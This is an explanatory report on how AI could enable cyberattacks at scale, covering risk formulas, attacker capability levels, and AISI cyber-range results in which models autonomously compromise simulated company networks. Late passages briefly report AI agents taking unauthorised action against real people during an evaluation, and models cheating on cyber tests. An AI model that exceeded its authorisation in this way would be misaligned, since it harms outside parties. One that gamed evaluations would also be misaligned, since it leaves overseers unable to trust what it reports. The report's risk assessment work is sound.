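# How AI could enable cyberattacks at scale, and how that risk is assessed from the features of networked systems

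## What a cyberattack involves and how its risk is broken down

A cyberattack is an attempt to steal, alter, lock or destroy information, or to stop a computer system from working, without the owner's permission. Criminals do it for money, governments for intelligence or military advantage, activists for a cause, and some hackers for the challenge. Attacks are common. In the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (2025), produced for Britain's technology and interior ministries (DSIT and the Home Office), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, equivalent to about 612,000 firms.

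AI can help attackers because much of their work consists of reading code, writing code and trying things until one works, and AI systems have become good at all three. But more capable attackers do not necessarily cause more damage. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), names three things that a successful attack needs: capability, motive and opportunity. The attacker brings the capability and the motive. The opportunity comes from weaknesses in the defender's systems, and it is the only one of the three that the defender controls. Estimating the risk from AI therefore requires looking at the networks under attack as well as at the AI.

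### One intrusion, from first access to damage

The NCSC divides a cyberattack on a company, such as a hypothetical regional food distributor with 300 employees, into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect.

During the survey, the attacker looks for weak points in the company's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could enter a system or affect it. The distributor's attack surface includes its website, its staff's email accounts, the laptops that managers take home, and the connection an outside firm uses to maintain the warehouse equipment. It also includes the company's dependencies, which are the software, services and suppliers that its systems need to work. The distributor depends on a payroll service, an accounting package and the firm that stores its order database. It did not build any of these and can inspect few of them.

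Delivery means getting into a position to reach a weak point. In the breach that follows, the attacker uses the weak point to gain unauthorised access. The weak point is often a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and the code that takes advantage of it is an exploit. John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, stress that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are distinct tasks that need different skills. Their paper, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), uses "vulnerability" only for such flaws in software or hardware. NCSC also applies the word to misused features and human mistakes. Some intrusions need no exploit at all, such as when an attacker guesses an easy password.

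A patch is an update that removes a software vulnerability. The vendor takes time to write it, and users then take time to install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know of, so no patch for it exists. An n-day is one that the vendor has known of for n days. It may still lack a patch, or the patch may have been out for months while the distributor's IT department put off installing it. Zero-days tend to belong to well-resourced attackers until they become public. According to NCSC, other people then develop reusable attacks from them, and these soon join the off-the-shelf tools that attackers of every kind try first.

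In the last stage, the attacker carries out his aim. He may first explore the network, extend his access to more machines and secure a way back in. Then he copies the customer records, diverts payments, or locks the order database and demands a ransom, leaving the lorries idle. Most of the financial damage occurs at this stage, which is why early detection is so valuable to the defender.

Researchers who want a finer division usually use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, groups this behaviour into "tactics", which are the goals an attacker pursues. The catalogue for ordinary business networks has 15 tactics, which run from reconnaissance and initial access, through persistence (keeping a foothold) and lateral movement (going from one machine to others), to exfiltration (taking data out) and impact. Older papers list 14 because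 MITRE split the tactic of evading defences into two in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

In a real attack, the attacker may skip some of these tactics and return to others several times. To estimate risk, however, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack as a sequence of steps. It includes only the tactics without which a given kind of attack would fail, and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every one. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, the attack succeeds about a third of the time. Raising the chance to 90% at every step nearly doubles the overall success rate, to about 59%. Because every step is necessary, a defender who reliably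 blocks one of them stops the attack.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the chain is a simplification. Each step can only succeed or fail, whereas a real intruder may map half a network or steal only part of the data. The chain also leaves out steps that improve an attacker's chances but are not necessary.

### A costly breach and an attack at scale

If the distributor loses a week's trade and pays for a long clean-up, the result may be a disaster for its owners, but the effect on the economy is small because competitors fill the shelves. An attack at scale can do more damage to the economy, and the term covers two situations that call for different defences.

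One is a large number of separate victims. A criminal group might break into 200 distributors over a year, using whatever weakness each one has. NCSC calls an attack untargeted when the attacker does not care who the victim is and tries as many devices, services or users as possible. It advises every organisation with an internet connection to expect such attacks. The better-defended firms escape, and the losses are spread over time, so specialists who have finished repairing one company can move on to the next.

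The other situation is a single shared failure. If all 200 distributors depend on the same order-management software, an attacker who compromises the software's maker can stop all of them on the same morning. Losses that hit many organisations at once because they share a cause are called correlated losses. The total loss may be no larger than in the first case, but no competitor can take over the deliveries and there are too few repair crews. Good security at any one distributor makes little difference if the attack comes through a supplier it trusts.

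A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, so the attacker does not have to break into each system separately. Some worms need a person's help, such as opening an email attachment, and others need none. The victims may have nothing in common except that they run the same vulnerable software. Two well-known worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, date from 2017.

### Who attacks, and with what resources

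An estimate of risk also needs a way to distinguish attackers by capability, from teenage amateurs to foreign intelligence services. Most researchers on AI and cyber risk now use a scale that the American policy research institute RAND (2024) devised for a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. It has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each level includes the capabilities of those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full. The table combines them with Halstead and Righetti's estimates of the number of actors whose best operations reach each level.

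| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 100 to 1,000 |
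| OC4 | 100 people with varied experience, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities | About 5 |

The counts in the last column are rough estimates from a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Each state counts as one actor, however many hacking teams it runs. The counts also exclude insiders, such as disgruntled employees, whom RAND places at OC3. Insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but they start with access that the syndicate would have to gain.

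The scale rates operations rather than the people behind them, so a careless, untargeted attack by a capable criminal group counts as an OC2 operation. Even a small number of actors can carry out many attacks. By RAND's definition, the leading cyber nations can each carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. RAND acknowledges the drawbacks of combining money, staff, skill, infrastructure and prior access into one number, and describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum.

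The numbers are rough, but the steepness of the scale explains much of the worry about AI. From OC2 to OC3, the budget rises a hundredfold and the number of actors falls at least tenfold. If AI enabled the typical OC2 hacker to do the work of an OC3 group, the number of actors able to mount an OC3-level attack would grow from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000. That is a big assumption, because OC3 groups also have money and an established infrastructure for attacks, which an AI model does not provide. Many people who could launch a serious attack would also not want to.

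### Risk as a product of four factors

To turn all this into an estimate, researchers borrow a definition from older fields such as nuclear safety, where risk is how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm that it does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt it to the misuse of AI by splitting the first term in two. That gives four factors:

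expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, changes in them compound. In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Doubling both the number of attackers and the probability of success raises that to $40 million.

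Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI may affect the two for different reasons. Easier or more profitable attacks draw in new people, while automation lets existing attackers try more often. They judge that separating the two makes the estimates more accurate and adds little complexity, but they are wary of dividing the risk much further without good reason. Experts judging a very narrow step may each picture a different attack, and their combined estimates can then describe a scenario that none of them had in mind.

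Analysts calculate the risk at least twice. The first calculation assumes that attackers get no significant help from AI, and its result is the baseline risk. The second includes help from AI and usually gives an equal or higher figure. The increase over the baseline is the uplift. In both calculations, the factors need to be reasonably consistent with each other. For example, if AI leads many beginners to attempt attacks, the number of attackers rises but their average skill falls, so an analyst who raises the first factor may have to lower the third.

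Expected annual loss is also an average, so it can be the same for both kinds of scale. Ten breaches a year at $1 million each give an expected annual loss of $10 million, and so does one shared failure that costs $1 billion and happens about once a century. An insurer or a government would prepare for these very differently. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate a range of outcomes, which lets them state the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum.

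AI can directly affect all four factors, though some more clearly than others. It can enable more people to attack, speed up each attempt and make individual steps in the chain more likely to succeed. It may also increase damage, less directly, by helping an attacker choose richer victims or work out how large a ransom a company can pay. When Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, no single factor accounted for most of the uplift across them.

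The network limits how much AI can help an attacker. An exploit for a flaw that the distributor patched last week fails, no matter how quickly an AI wrote it, and a machine that no attacker can reach does not add to the number of worthwhile attempts. The probability of success therefore depends heavily on what an organisation exposes and how fast it fixes flaws. Damage per success depends even more on the victim's situation, specifically whether the distributor kept working backups and how many other companies relied on the system that went down. Attackers' use of AI does not change these conditions, but defenders can change them, and may use AI to find their own flaws sooner and install patches faster.

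## What AI systems can do in controlled attack tests

To estimate uplift, analysts need to know how well AI systems can attack. Most of the public evidence comes from tests in which researchers choose or build a target, tell an AI system to attack it and record how far it gets. Some tests are short puzzles, some use vulnerabilities found in real code, and some use whole simulated networks. All of them measure what AI can do alone, so estimating how much a person gains from using AI requires separate studies of users.

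### Puzzles, real code and simulated networks

The puzzles are usually capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The researcher hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a small system with a security weakness, and the AI passes if it retrieves the flag. A computer can grade the answers, so researchers can test many models on many tasks and track progress over years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sorts its puzzles by difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

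Puzzles test skills in isolation, so a high score does not show that a model can combine those skills in a long attack. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that many public puzzle sets have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading AI developers support. Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a widely used set. Scores on Cybench and BountyBench are inputs to some risk estimates.

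In tests on real code, the AI is given a program that people use. It may have to reproduce a known vulnerability, write an exploit for it, or look for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, called zero-days. Meserole reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley found 15 zero-days this way in 2025, and that Google's Big Sleep system found about 20 that summer. Later systems found flaws in software as widely used as Firefox and Linux. A new discovery is good evidence of skill because the AI cannot have memorised the answer from its training data. But to benefit from a vulnerability, an attacker must also reach a machine that has it and do something useful after getting in, and tests on code alone leave out most of that work.

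A cyber range is a simulated network built for testing attack and defence. The AI receives a goal, such as stealing a particular file, and has to plan the attack, link many steps and recover from its mistakes. Of these tests, this is the closest to a real intrusion. But ranges take months to build, so few exist. AISI had only two in May 2026, so it did not use them to estimate the pace of progress.

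### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI has published results on two simulated company networks, a weakly defended one called The Last Ones and a hardened one called Zero Energy. The table lists them in order of difficulty. Evaluators limit how much work a model can do by capping the number of tokens it can process. A token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Token limit, or median time and cost of a success |
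|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
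| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with some access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The steps fall into nine milestones, which let evaluators measure partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps.

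In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the earlier version, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never finished it.

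AISI concluded from the first success only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had some access. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI had planted a route for the model to find.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated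 technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had applied known techniques.

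GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted this with the five months AISI spent building the test. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares building a test with passing it. The comparison does not show how long human attackers would need. It also uses the fastest run, which took about a third as long as the median one.

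AISI also accidentally gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started in a position like that of an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

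### How fast AI is improving

AISI uses its puzzles to measure the pace of progress. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expected it to succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

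In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

All of these estimates come from tests that limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The latest version, in AISI's *More compute, more capability* from mid-2026, also uses a limit of 50 million. With the larger limit, the trend for models released over the previous year is about 60% steeper. That would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to roughly three months, but this is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different periods. The larger limit also raised the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours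 to about 14 hours.

The longest horizons are the least certain. Only six of the puzzles AISI described in May would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they were too easy to show the limit of its ability. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The doubling time of 4.7 months is more certain. Leaving out any one model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results for software tasks from the research non-profit METR imply a similar figure of 4.2 months.

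Meserole argued in June 2026 that the newest models were on trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a well-known software engineering benchmark would reach 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later reached 93%. These scores are weak evidence against an acceleration, because one would be hard to see on a benchmark capped at 100%. Even a steady trend would not be very reassuring, because a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year.

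### Why AgentCyberRange gave lower scores

Researchers at Fudan University in China got much lower scores from some models of the same generation. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. The systems often overlooked parts of the attack surface, did well in one run and badly in the next, and set off honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder). Liu and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

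GPT-5.5 is older than the Astra models, which partly explains the contrast with Zero Energy. AISI did not report testing GPT-5.5 on Zero Energy, so The Last Ones is a better comparison. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten attempts. That rate is not directly comparable with the 31.7% figure, because AISI counted completed attacks, while Liu and colleagues measured the share of tasks solved.

Scoring matters even more for the web applications, where each system had to find as many vulnerabilities as it could. A system that found a sixth of them got a low score, though a real attacker may need only one. The systems also found some real vulnerabilities outside the benchmark, including previously unknown ones in popular software.

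Several features of the design also made the tasks harder. In the basic setting, the AI received only the address of its target. With more specific hints, GPT-5.5's success rate doubled on the web applications, to 33.0%, and rose by about half in the networks, to 46.3%, so much of the difficulty evidently lay in working out where to look. The networks contained many machines with no useful weakness, and some had antivirus software or a simulated operator who reacted to suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues also limited the number of steps each system could take. Such limits can determine the result, as in AISI's tests, where no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

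Nobody has varied these features one at a time across both sets of tests, so it is unknown how much each contributes. But the low scores are a weak reason to dismiss the AISI results, especially for newer models.

### Objections to the tests

A real company may notice an intruder and remove them from its network. The test The Last Ones had no defenders to do this, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy did have automated security controls, but no human defenders were there to spot the model and shut it out. AISI therefore cautions that success on the range leaves open how well a model could stay hidden, hold on to its foothold or cause harm in a company's real network.

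Experiments suggest that active defenders make AI attacks much less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time in undefended networks and 0–55% when AI defenders were present. In one scenario, the defender protected all 15 machines. In another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. The strongest model in these experiments was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models might be better at both attack and defense.

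Avoiding detection also seems to be improving more slowly than other skills. The AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged a 100% success rate on short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with the same model's perfect record on Zero Energy. The two evaluators may set different standards for "hardened", and the extra access in Zero Energy may have helped.

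Another objection is that the researchers told the models to attack. For Zero Energy, they also switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the results do not show that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra in this way. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest capability threshold in its safety framework, and has committed to add safeguards for models that reach it. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter restrictions and reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals.

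The instruction to attack is realistic for estimating misuse, because a criminal would give it too. The missing safeguards are a more serious limitation, which Zero Energy does not address. But safeguards on one company's model only help until attackers can get an equally capable model without them, most likely an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

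AI agents do not always need explicit instructions to act against targets. AISI disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Zero Energy reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, well within the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows for an attack by a lone amateur. This largely answers the concern that generous budgets might make a model look more useful to criminals than it is, although the figure excludes the work of setting up and directing the model. Small budgets can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI explains that older models tended to get stuck early, so giving them more tokens rarely helped. Newer models keep making progress, and about 8% of AISI's puzzles were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

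Simulated networks also differ from real ones. The Last Ones had a planted attack route, so models may only be able to find weaknesses that someone has arranged for them. Zero Energy addresses this concern better than any other test, but it is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

Network size may matter less than one would expect. *RangeFactory* (2026) placed each of 287 attack sequences in four different surrounding networks and found that larger networks reduced the AI's success only moderately, although the AI put much more effort into exploring them. But the AI had detailed information about its targets in this comparison, and an attacker without that information might find a large network much harder to attack.

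Models can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success count is therefore convincing only if someone has checked how the model succeeded.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* summarises another argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and yet no catastrophe followed its release. According to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had not, as late as November 2026, seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. These observations are a good reason not to predict damage directly from test scores. They are weaker evidence about the models' abilities, because effective safeguards, a shortage of motivated attackers or a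 delay could also explain them.

### NCSC's conclusion

NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the day AISI published them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

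NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. Those most at risk do not meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two sets of security standards that NCSC promotes. It expects that defenders could usually detect such attacks, though they would still need to respond in time for detection to help.

The NCSC advises organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, patch those that remain exposed within hours, and replace old systems they can no longer patch or monitor. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, and says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

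## How AI lowers the skill, labour and cost an attack needs

How much extra damage AI causes depends on who uses it and what limited them before. Would-be attackers may lack training or time, their attacks may cost more than they would earn, or defenders may react before the attackers finish. AI can help with each of these problems, and in doing so it affects different factors in the risk equation.

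| What changes | Factor it mainly raises | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Novices can do work that used to take training | Number of attackers | Each novice is more likely to succeed, but the average attacker may become less skilled |
| Experts get more done per hour | Attempts per attacker | Success becomes more likely if they spend the saved time on preparation |
| Attacks that used to lose money become profitable | Attempts per attacker, and the number of attackers if profits draw in new ones | Damage per success rises if attackers tailor their demands, and falls if they move to smaller victims |
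| Attacks outpace the defenders' response | Probability of success | Damage per success rises because the intruder has time to finish |

Murray and colleagues group these effects into efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims). In their nine risk models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Experiments with people have not settled which group benefits more either.

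### RAND's trial with novices and technical users

The most careful experiment is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, but none of them expert hackers. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group worked without AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants worked on three simulated attacks, each a series of linked questions. The tasks covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

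AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The estimates for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

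The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, and perhaps the motivation to continue, rather than a steady advantage at every step. Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

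Aguirre and colleagues report only limited evidence that novices benefit more from AI. Dividing 157 people by skill level and access to AI leaves small groups, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the 18-point gain could also be due to chance. The comparison of speeds is weaker still because it includes only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished.

The trial also tested chatbots, which give advice but leave the work to a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions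 and intervened only when a process got stuck.

RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves instead of holding a second trial, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one. Not every run started from scratch either. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, which Sperisen and colleagues treat as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. Even so, the result makes the trial a poor guide to what novices can do now, because an agent does much of the work that the trial's participants could not.

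Two other studies differ on how AI affects less skilled users. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack scenarios, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. (A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools.) In a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box, elite teams using AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as human-only teams, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The figure across all skill levels was up to 1.4 times, and less skilled teams did worse. The company did not assign AI at random, so the 120 teams that used it may have differed in other ways from the 958 that did not.

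Both patterns could be real. A good hacker can tell when an agent is wasting time and redirect it, and so can get a lot out of an unreliable one. A novice depends on the agent working without supervision. As agents need less direction, the novice's disadvantage should shrink, as RAND's follow-up suggests.

### Google DeepMind's search for the expensive steps

Experiments that count completed tasks do not show which parts of an attack require fewer resources with AI. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), published by Google DeepMind in March 2025, introduced an approach to that question based on the resources each part requires. It argued that the main danger was that AI would drastically reduce the resources needed for steps that had kept most people from attempting advanced attacks, such as finding a zero-day, which could take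 specialists months.

The researchers drew seven typical attack patterns from public records of major incidents and over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group. They list only six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks on website databases, and zero-day attacks. In each pattern, they looked for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers usually struggle. They judged a step's difficulty by the time, effort and knowledge it took and by how hard it was to repeat against many targets.

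DeepMind and outside partners then wrote 50 new test challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their collection of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Testing each new model on the same collection would show how much AI had reduced the cost of attacking, and at which steps.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 cybersecurity challenges. It solved 12 of them, but none of the 12 hardest. It solved 40% of those on avoiding detection, but about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made small errors in long sequences of commands, or kept trying generic approaches that did not work. The researchers concluded that AI let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but could not carry out a complete attack or help much with a high-impact one.

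AISI's results on Zero Energy show that this conclusion is out of date for newer models. The bottleneck may also have moved from exploitation to evasion. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better on exploitation than on evasion, the reverse of DeepMind's result, though the tests differ too much to compare their scores directly.

The method is less dated than the findings, because using it again only requires repeating the tests. Its weakness is that it starts from records of past attempts, which show what attackers tried when AI was much less capable and may leave out attacks that nobody considered worth trying.

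### Why small targets become worth attacking

A criminal's attack has to earn more than it costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express this in a simple formula. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the vulnerability and writing the exploit

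The formula explains why criminals have concentrated on popular software. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million for a program with 10 million users and $50,000 for a program with 10,000 users. If the attacker succeeds against 1% of users and makes $20 from each, he gains $1 million from the popular program and loses $48,000 on the obscure one. If AI cuts the cost of the second exploit to $1,000, he profits by $1,000. That is a small sum, but there are many obscure programs, and their makers often have little money for security.

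AI could also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware gangs typically lock all of a victim's files and demand payment, because nobody has time to read the files of thousands of victims. An AI model can read them and work out what each victim would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. Without human help, a model found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

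Cost was still an obstacle in 2025. When AI searched the same emails for passwords, it found twice as many as conventional software, with fewer false alarms, but processing the emails cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make such attacks profitable eventually. They also argued that AI's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, since failing in 10% of attempts loses only 10% of the value. That argument is convincing for mass attacks on strangers, but in a long intrusion into one company, a single mistake can alert the victim and end the attack.

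Carlini and colleagues expected the change to come first in obscure programs because they assumed that AI could not yet match experts on well-protected software, an assumption that did not hold for long. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits, at about $1,000 each, for six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. The experiments took place offline, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome.

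The Firefox result also depended on speed, because the model worked from published security fixes and had to finish before they reached users. A faster attacker benefits only if defenders, who also have AI, do not speed up by as much. But Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

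### Was skilled labour the main limit on attackers?

The case for expecting a large change in cyberattacks is that skilled labour has been scarce and AI makes it abundant. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that this scarcity has protected most organisations for more than a decade. A sophisticated attack can take experts months, so attackers have either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used automated tools to attack thousands of victims in the same way.

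The food distributor with 300 employees was hardly worth months of an expert attacker's time, and basic precautions protected it from many automated attacks. AI agents could end this trade-off between tailoring and scale because they can adapt to each victim and work on thousands at once for little extra money. The distributor might then face the kind of tailored attack that used to be aimed mainly at banks. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need to develop offensive AI inside audited cyber ranges to learn what attacks to expect.

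Much of cybercrime stopped depending on skill years ago. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. It describes an industry in which some groups sell access to hacked systems, others rent out networks of infected machines, and customers buy attacks as a service. Low-paid workers with almost no technical skill can run many of the operations.

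In this market, beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. Many newcomers also valued the friendships and status on the forums as much as the knowledge, and an AI tutor is a poor substitute for those. Skilled members used AI mostly for ordinary programming.

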